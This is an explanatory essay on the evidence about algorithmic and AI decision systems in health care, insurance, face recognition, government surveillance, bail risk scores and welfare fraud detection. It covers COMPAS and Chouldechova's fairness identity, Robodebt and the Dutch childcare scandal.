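*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 visits in four health systems. It outperformed the original in all four, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. But when the threshold was set to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Much of this is due to the low base rate of sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest area under the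 curve, but so few of its patients developed sepsis that four out of five flags were false.

According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, three years after its replacement came out. That is a poor response to such a well-publicised fault. But neither validation study tested whether the alarm changed how many patients died, so neither can show that patients were worse off with it than without it.

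A randomised trial suggests that even the first version could do some good. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran it with 598 patients in MetroHealth's emergency department in 2019. For about half of them, the model's warning appeared in the record and went to a pharmacist. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours under standard care, and spent slightly more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital. The trial was small and in a single department, but having a pharmacist whose job includes responding to the warnings may well matter as much as the model's accuracy.

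### Insurers and the length of a stay

Software that helps an insurer decide when to stop paying for care can cost a family its savings, a more serious harm than the time a nurse loses to a false sepsis alarm. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, sets out the allegations.

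Such an estimate can be accurate and still do harm. If half of all patients with a certain fracture go home within 20 days, 20 days is a good forecast for the group, but the other half need longer. A care team can use the estimate to plan, but an insurer that treats it as a limit will cut off patients who heal more slowly. According to the newsletter, internal documents show that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

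UnitedHealth disputes that the tool decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" and says that the company's care coordinators can approve coverage, but only a physician can deny it, after reviewing the individual case. The company employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 physicians who review cases.

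The complaint alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, and that about 90 percent of those who did won. Posts on social media often misleadingly call this a "90% error rate" for the tool. Out of 10,000 denials, the alleged figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no way to tell how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, though a sick man of 91 may not appeal however good his case is. Across private Medicare plans, more than 80 percent of appeals succeeded in 2023, so the reversals don't by themselves show that software caused the wrongful denials.

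*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This suggests the tool may have increased denials, but the new contractor and the new tool arrived together, and either could have caused the rise. The surviving claims are about contract law and depend on whether physicians and clinical staff made the decisions, as UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents. The court ordered the company to disclose how it developed and used the tool and what incentives its staff had, but not the tool's data or source code. Outsiders therefore still can't test nH Predict as Obermeyer's team tested the care-management software.

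The court has not yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in a separate case over automated denials, members of the insurer Cigna asked a court on 30 October to let them represent 3 million people.

### Medicare's experiment

Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance for Americans over 65 and some disabled people, used to require very little prior authorisation (approval before treatment). In January 2026 it began WISeR, a six-year trial in six states. Private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments that officials consider prone to waste. Medicare pays the companies a percentage of the savings from denied claims and says it will penalise them for bad decisions, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026).

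Officials had a real spending problem. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, spending on skin substitutes, one of the treatments, reached $10.3 billion in 2024, and the average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. Medicare says only a licensed clinician can recommend refusing payment.

The pilot started badly. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer, Bill Curry, who spent ten hours on the road to get one back injection. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewers refused the operation because of numbness. Doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled such details. The head of Humata Health, which reviews Oklahoma's requests, said he had heard of no such errors. TechTarget's *CMS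 prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports on government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain. According to the group, the records show that within three months Medicare had demanded explanations or corrective plans from at least four of the six companies.

The best evidence on the trial's effect is a research letter in JAMA by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent relative to the earlier level, and the other targeted services by 19.5 percent. Neprash said they could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

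That uncertainty makes it hard to call the trial a success or a scandal. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the AI from those of prior authorisation itself, which caused delays long before anyone automated it. The software may matter mainly because it makes reviews cheap enough to extend to many more treatments. Medicare plans to add services, and in the summer Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end the trial. *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office had found in May that Medicare should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it.

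### Advice from general-purpose models

Patients and doctors now also ask general-purpose models medical questions. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. It kept the symptoms in each case the same and varied only the description of the patient, so any difference in the recommendations had to come from that description. The models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often when the patient was described as rich. For some groups of gay and transgender patients, they suggested mental health assessments about six or seven times as often as doctors thought justified.

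Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested models in conditions closer to everyday use in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of the scenarios. Nearly 1,300 members of the public worked through the same scenarios. Those who consulted a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 35 percent, no better than those who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would. People left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion out of several. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much stronger ones. A stronger model might ask about the symptoms people leave out, but high scores on medical examinations would not show that it does.

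Clinicians may get more from such tools. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, where an OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes and warned them about possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI took part in the study. Patients in the two groups reported feeling better at about the same rate, so the benefit to their health remains unproved.

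### Breast screening

The strongest evidence that medical AI helps patients comes from mammography. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either this standard reading or one in which software first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, guided by the software's marks.

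Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in The Lancet. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent with standard reading, and false alarms were no more common. Cancers found between screenings, which are often dangerous ones that a radiologist missed, were slightly rarer in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the new method was no worse. Radiologists also had 44 percent fewer readings.

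Breast screening has an unusually good target for prediction, because a biopsy can establish whether a woman has cancer regardless of how much she has spent on doctors. But finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives, since some tumours would never have caused trouble. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

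## Face recognition and linked databases

When software matches a face in a security video to a name, the closest thing to a confirming test is a proper police investigation, and in several known cases officers made an arrest without one. In other uses of face recognition, mistakes are rare and officers correct them on the spot. The risk of harm depends largely on how many faces the software searches and what people do with the result.

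### From a photograph to a match

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers called a template. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how developers train the software to do this. They give a neural network pairs of photographs and adjust it so that the templates become more alike when both photographs show the same person and less alike when they show different people. The trained network can then produce useful templates for faces outside its training data. To compare two faces, the software scores how similar their templates are and counts a score above a chosen threshold as a match.

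A passport gate makes one such comparison, between the traveller's face and the passport photo. A police search compares one face with everyone in a stored set, called a gallery, which may hold millions of people. The police search is much harder because every extra person in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to match.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition products that companies submit. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) uses an invented example to show how small error rates grow as a search makes more comparisons. The gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons, and two different men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery compares her with all 20,000 women, so it produces a false match about one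 time in five. For a man who isn't in the gallery, the figure is about one in 125. Some newer search methods avoid this growth.

Detectives have traditionally searched without a similarity threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, no matter who is in the picture. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, all eight are innocent people who look like the culprit.

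NIST also warns that a similarity score is not the probability of a match. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) describes a case in which the score looked like a probability. Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a 12-year-old girl. They arrested Robert Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away, after the software returned a "93 percent match" for him.

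### Scanning a crowd

In live face recognition, cameras scan passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If 100,000 people walk past and 10 of them are on the list, software that finds 90 percent of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else will produce 9 correct alerts and about 100 wrong ones. More than nine in ten alerts are wrong because, as with sepsis, the base rate is low.

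London's Metropolitan Police report a far lower rate of false alerts. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force's head, Mark Rowley, says that more than three million faces passed its cameras in a year, with 12 false alerts. That is four per million, or 250 times lower than the rate in the example. At that rate, 100,000 passers-by would usually produce no false alerts. A threshold strict enough to achieve this will presumably let some wanted people walk past, and the count of false alerts doesn't include those misses.

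Police defend live facial recognition mainly by citing arrests. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 led to 962 arrests, more than a quarter of which were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The courts were already looking for 549 of those arrested, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. One woman arrested during a later trial of the technology in Croydon, south London, had been wanted for more than 20 years for failing to appear in court over an assault.

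False alerts in London also seem to do limited damage, because an officer can check the person's identity within minutes. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the system wrongly flagged 10 people during the same 12 months. The alerts led to no arrests, and officers didn't stop four of the 10.

The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* gives the force's figures for Croydon, where crime fell by 10.5 percent from the same period a year earlier, and violence against women and girls fell by 21 percent. But police activity around the cameras may also have deterred offenders, and crime may have been falling anyway. A comparison with similar town centres that had no cameras would be more convincing.

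Results also depend on whether people on the watchlist pass the cameras. In a British Transport Police trial at some of London's busiest stations, the cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The campaign group called the figures laughable. Accurate software could produce such figures if nobody on the watchlist came by, but the figures make it harder to justify scanning so many people.

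### Whose faces the software confuses

Eight of the 10 people the London system wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, and a fair comparison would also require knowing what share of the people scanned were Black. Still, researchers had good reason to expect such a result.

The best-known early evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test collections consisted mostly of light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types. The products' error rates were 6.3 to 12.1 percent overall, but 20.8 to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned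 men.

The European portraits tended to be sharper, which could have caused the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality and included both lighter and darker faces, and found the same pattern.

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising a person, although NIST complains that news coverage often confuses them. The products are also nearly ten years old. The Federation of American Scientists reports NIST's results for the best face recognition product of 2025. Searching a database of 1.6 million mugshots, it missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches, and gave a false match in about one in 300 searches for someone who wasn't in the database. Accuracy has continued to improve. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's latest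 tests, reports that its errors in the visa and border test have fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry.

Differences between groups have been harder to reduce. They are small for missed matches but large for false matches. For the top-ranked product in March 2025, the false match rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Among the ten best products, the average false match rate for West Africans was about 23 times that for Eastern Europeans. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes such gaps partly to training data with too few faces from some groups, and notes that they occur even when the photographs are excellent.

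The most extreme ratios may be unreliable, because small groups give noisy estimates and a visa photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a software error. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation's researchers that in practice the gap between racial groups is about 1.5 to one, though vendors have an interest in reporting a low number. The Federation found that some developers had greatly reduced the gap from one version of their product to the next, while others had let it grow. A police force can therefore avoid some of the bias by choosing its software carefully.

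### How a lookalike became a defendant

Security cameras produce much worse pictures than those NIST uses in its tests. The case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland, began with security camera pictures. Yu and Wessler tell her story in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has taken up her case.

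In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. An investigator at the bank sent an image from the security footage to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. A person on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name and photograph. The investigator told police in Montgomery County that the identification came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator told police in the other two counties even less, writing that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was a suspect in Montgomery County, which made the software's suggestion look like the result of a police inquiry.

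The detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked similar. That was hardly independent evidence, because the software had picked Williams for that reason. None of them tried to find out whether she had been in Maryland, though social media posts tagged with her location would have placed her in Oklahoma. They also ignored a name on a fraudulent cheque. When they applied for arrest warrants, they did not tell the court about the face recognition search, so the court had no reason to question it.

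In June 2021, Williams went along on her daughter's food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma, where guards found the warrants during a routine identity check. She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in Maryland, before prosecutors dropped the last of the charges. She also lost her job.

Hers was the fourteenth publicly known wrongful arrest of this kind in the United States, by the ACLU's count in April 2026. Counts vary by source, and the Federation of American Scientists had reported at least nine in March. Most of the people arrested were Black, but Williams and Dillon are white. In at least seven cases, police put the person the software had flagged into a photo lineup, and a witness picked that person. The flagged person had been selected for looking like the culprit and the others in the lineup looked less like him, so the lineup mostly repeated the software's match.

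Fourteen is small compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police made using face recognition in its first five years, but it is a minimum. A defendant who never learns about the search can't challenge it, and Williams learned about the one in his case only later.

Better procedures can help. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that the department's face recognition searches have fallen 91 percent since 2023.

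### When the match is correct

Better software and stricter rules on evidence would protect people like Williams, but they would do much less for someone the software identifies correctly. Suppose a government films a lawful march and the software correctly names all 20,000 marchers. An audit like "Gender Shades" would find no bias, and the government would have an accurate list of its opponents. The Federation of American Scientists notes that China has used face recognition widely to watch its Uyghur population, and that people who know they are under surveillance may stay away from protests.

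This kind of harm gets worse as the systems improve, so Gebru's phrase "faulty, unreliable systems" doesn't cover it. Nearly all of the three million faces that London's cameras scanned belonged to people the police weren't looking for. Those people's main protection is the content of the watchlist and the rules on what data police keep. A force that now looks for men wanted for rape could add protest organisers to its watchlist without changing any software.

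US immigration enforcement combines both kinds of harm. In spring 2025 the Department of Homeland Security introduced Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to scan the faces of people they stop. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on several government databases and that the department holds more than 1.2 billion face images. It also reports that agents have used the app on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. If a search covered all those images and wrongly matched one in a million, it would produce about 1,200 false matches.

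A quick and accurate face scan could spare a citizen a night in detention, but Wired's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* found that the app's design doesn't allow reliable identification in the street. The article estimates that agents have used the app more than 100,000 times. According to the ACLU of Wisconsin, the app's result can outweigh a birth certificate. A citizen whom the app misidentifies would then have few ways to prove their citizenship to the agent.

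For people whom the app identifies correctly, the greater concern is the record it leaves. Illinois has sued the department, claiming that it keeps all scans for 15 years, including those of US citizens (Biometric Update, *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*). Just Futures Law (2026), an advocacy group, cites reports that agents told protesters their faces would go into a database, and that some people lost their fast-track airport screening soon after a scan. If the scans caused those losses, a record from one encounter had consequences in an unrelated part of government.

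Local police have since received a version of the app, which displays an instruction either to contact immigration officers or to let the person go. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* also mentions that records from commercial data brokers may be added. A phone that can search several government databases on the street is very close to the linked systems that Baran warned Congress about.

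### Asking questions of everyone's records

Until recently, joining such records took an analyst who knew how each database was organised and could query each one separately. An AI agent can do much of that work from a question in ordinary English. Suppose an official types, "Which government employees went to Saturday's march?" The agent writes a query for phones that were near the route on Saturday, and another to find where each phone usually is at night. It looks up the names for those addresses in a property register, compares them with a payroll file and writes a summary.

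Each record may be harmless by itself. The model may also mistake someone who lives above a shop on the route for a marcher, and a well-written summary would hide the mistake, as the translation of "good morning" did.

In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), the computer scientist David Bader argues that profiling millions of Americans "used to be computationally impractical" and is now trivial. He somewhat overstates the change, since credit bureaus have kept files on millions of people for decades. General-purpose models reduce the skilled labour that each new question requires. That labour used to limit how many people a government could examine closely, regardless of what the law allowed.

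The issue led to an open conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, the Pentagon asked AI companies in January for unrestricted access to their models. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful purposes". The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wanted permission to collect and process commercial data, including people's locations and browsing histories. Anthropic instead offered to let the National Security Agency use its technology on classified foreign intelligence material.

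The Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, dismissed its conditions as "ideological whims" (quoted in The Spokesman-Review) and classified it as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), another civil liberties group, supported the company in court, describing how much data the government collects and the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026). The ACLU, which had taken up Williams's case, was thus on the same side as a company that warns of superintelligence.

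Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) found few laws that limit what the government can do with AI, so requiring its uses to be "lawful" restricts it very little. Amodei argued that AI mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

A single supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Those agreements may contain their own limits. Senator Ron Wyden had already written to Anthropic and three rivals to ask whether they prohibit government customers from using their products to analyse commercial location and browsing data.

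## Risk scores in courts and welfare offices

Courts and welfare offices use software to estimate what their files don't contain, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or whether a claimant has hidden income. The best-known argument about whether such software is fair began with COMPAS, a risk score used in courts. Welfare offices are responsible for some of the largest known cases of data-processing harm.

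### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe, an American company now called Equivant, designed the main score in COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to predict whether a defendant would commit a new offence within two years. In Broward County, Florida, staff took most new arrivals at the jail through a long questionnaire, and the software produced a score from 1 to 10 without using race as an input. The county used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

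In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, obtained the county's scores through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. Their article *Machine Bias* presented the results as evidence of racial bias. They counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and any new arrest within two years as reoffending, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Among defendants with no new arrest, the software had wrongly flagged 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white ones as low risk.

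Northpointe replied that a fair test should look at how often defendants with a given score reoffended. Among the defendants the software flagged, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants went on to reoffend, so a high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Otherwise, a judge would have had to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

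ProPublica answered that this was the perspective of the company's customers, mainly judges. A defendant who won't reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged, which was almost twice as high for Black defendants.

### Why both sides could be right

The two sides used the same data and described it correctly. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that their measures are mathematically linked.

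In a group of 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 50 percent, 500 will reoffend and 500 won't. If the software misses 40 percent of the reoffenders, it flags the other 300. If 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend, it must flag 500 people in total, including 200 who won't reoffend. Those 200 are 40 percent of the 500 people who won't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40 percent.

If 30 percent of another 1,000 defendants reoffend and the software performs just as well, it misses 40 percent of the 300 reoffenders and flags the other 180. If 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend, it flags 300 people in total, 120 of them wrongly. But 700 people in this group won't reoffend, so the false positive rate is only about 17 percent.

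Chouldechova's identity does the same calculation for any group:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders the software doesn't flag. The first bracket gives the number of reoffenders for each person who doesn't reoffend. The second gives the number of wrong flags for each correct one, and the last gives the share of reoffenders who are flagged.

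In the Broward data, the base rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. When base rates differ and a flag means the same thing in both groups, the false positive rates and the false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups. Better software could reduce the errors, but only software that never flagged the wrong person would avoid this conflict. The same limit applies to judges who sort defendants without software.

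The identity made some imbalance unavoidable, but not the whole gap that ProPublica found. COMPAS also caught 72 percent of the Black reoffenders but only 52 percent of the white reoffenders. If it had caught 72 percent of both groups, with the same share of correct flags, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32 percent instead of 23.

The identity also doesn't determine which measure a court should equalise. Chouldechova calculated that if a flag meant the same chance of reoffending for both races, and Black defendants had the same false positive rate as white defendants, the software would miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders. A court could instead set a different threshold for each race. Chouldechova thinks that accepting some difference in what a flag means may be the best choice in some cases, but different thresholds would be hard to justify to a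 white defendant who was jailed when a Black defendant with the same score was released.

The answer should depend partly on what happens to people who are flagged. If courts send high-scoring defendants to a drug treatment programme instead of jail, the group with more false positives gets more help.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the team had correctly dropped recent defendants with no new arrest, because it could not follow them for two full years, but had kept 998 equally recent defendants who had reoffended. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent but leaves the false positive rates unchanged, so it doesn't vindicate COMPAS. It somewhat weakens Northpointe's case, because it implies that only a little over half of the people flagged reoffended, compared with 61 percent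 in the original data.

### Arrests in place of crimes

All these figures use new arrests as a proxy for new crimes, just as spending was used as a proxy for illness. Arrests are a poor proxy because many people recorded as law-abiding may not have been caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015.

Arrest records are more misleading when police catch a larger share of offenders in some places than in others. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 people released into each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest three quarters of the offenders, but arrest only half of those in the second. The records will show reoffending rates of 30 and 20 percent, although the true rate is 40 percent in both. A score trained on those records will rate people in the first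 neighbourhood as riskier, and it will appear accurate when checked against later arrests.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute the common claim that making risk scores fairer makes the public less safe. A fairer score may match rearrest records less closely, but if those records are biased, the lost accuracy may be in predicting policing rather than crime. They also found that models of the type COMPAS appears to use made the racial bias in the data worse.

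Their argument undermines confident claims about what is lost by making scores fairer. It is weaker evidence that the fairer scores predict crime more accurately, because, as they acknowledge, reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. For the same reason, nobody can say how much of the difference between 51 and 39 percent comes from behaviour and how much from policing. Chouldechova's identity holds either way, but an unequal base rate can justify unequal treatment only to the extent that the records behind it are reliable.

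Missed court dates are a better outcome to predict because the court records them, regardless of what the police do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, recommend placing more confidence in studies that use such outcomes.

### Compared with what?

A court that drops its risk score still has to decide whom to release, and judges make mistakes too. The most influential comparison of judges with algorithmic predictions is a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. New York judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant won't return to court, so their decisions are unusually easy to compare with a prediction of that risk.

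Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg's team got around this by using the more or less random assignment of cases, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could take the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and work out which of them an algorithm would have jailed to match the strict judges' jailing rate. They could then compare the results.

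In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people than the judges did. It could instead jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime, and it could make such gains while reducing racial disparities. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk, apparently because they paid too much attention to the current charge. They often released high-risk defendants whose latest charge was minor.

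These gains came from a simulation in which the court always follows the algorithm, a machine-learning model the researchers built for the purpose. Most scores in actual use rely on older, simpler statistics. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one working system in this field that used machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested one of the simpler scores with real judges. The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates and new crimes, and a formula turns its scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the assessment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases and found that the recommendations didn't make the judges' decisions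 more accurate. Judges who saw a recommendation went against it in roughly a quarter of cases. This probably helped, since following the recommendations automatically would have produced worse decisions, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have attended court and committed no new crimes.

Overriding a score doesn't always help, though. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of judges in another bail system did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The rest outperformed the algorithm, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest they were better at choosing which extra facts to consider. The weaker judges were more inclined to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted very little.

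Together, the studies suggest that a good algorithm could improve on many judges, but the scores courts have bought so far have changed little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects on bail and sentencing have been modest at most. This also limits what the COMPAS figures can show about harm, since ProPublica measured errors in the scores and didn't establish how many people spent longer in jail because of them.

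### Debts that people had to disprove

A bail score at least goes to a judge, in a hearing where the defendant can have a lawyer. But welfare offices can stop a payment or demand money by letter, and the recipient then has to object.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to pick out claims for officials to check by hand, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials didn't learn why the model had flagged a claim. They also applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid childcare bill could force a family to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Over more than a decade, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Some lost their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in January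 2021.

The model was only partly to blame. Many families came under suspicion through investigations that officials had started themselves, and officials and courts read the law as requiring full repayment. An unbiased model would have spread suspicion more evenly, but families that had made small mistakes would still have faced ruin.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, harmed people without using machine learning. It divided the tax office's figure for a person's annual earnings by 26 and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. The average for the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software treats the student as having hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits, and calculates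 a debt.

Averaging is accurate only for people with a constant income, which people who need benefits for part of a year are among the least likely to have. Before Robodebt, officials asked employers for payslips when they found a mismatch. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes from years earlier, or accept the debt. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel".

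In both countries, the state accused people and left them to disprove the accusation. Software lets an office make thousands of wrong accusations with little effort, while each recipient has to deal with theirs separately. The Australian department had pursued about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, and at its peak Robodebt sent about that many notices in a week.

Appeals did little to stop either scheme. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the department let those rulings stand and went on averaging everyone else's income. Appeals that correct one case at a time are badly suited to an error that affects everybody in the same way. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019.

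American states have made similar mistakes. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* reports that Michigan's unemployment system accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and that an audit found that 93 percent of its flags were wrong. In Indiana, an automated system cut off benefits to Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital, and her appeal succeeded the day after she died.

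### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam wanted to avoid a repeat of the childcare scandal. Its model, Smart Check, was supposed to find welfare applications that deserved a closer look, a job staff already did by hand. Flagged applications would go to an investigator, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the model with journalists from MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* lists addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims among the information the model used.

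The city did most of what critics of such systems ask for. It left out nationality and gender, consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, tested for bias, and later let the journalists examine its work. The tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than other applicants. The developers then changed the weights of the past cases used to train the model, and the gap largely closed on the old data.

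The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023, and the bias returned in a different form, with Dutch applicants and women now wrongly flagged too often. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the model, and *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register of government algorithms, gives September 2023 as the end date.

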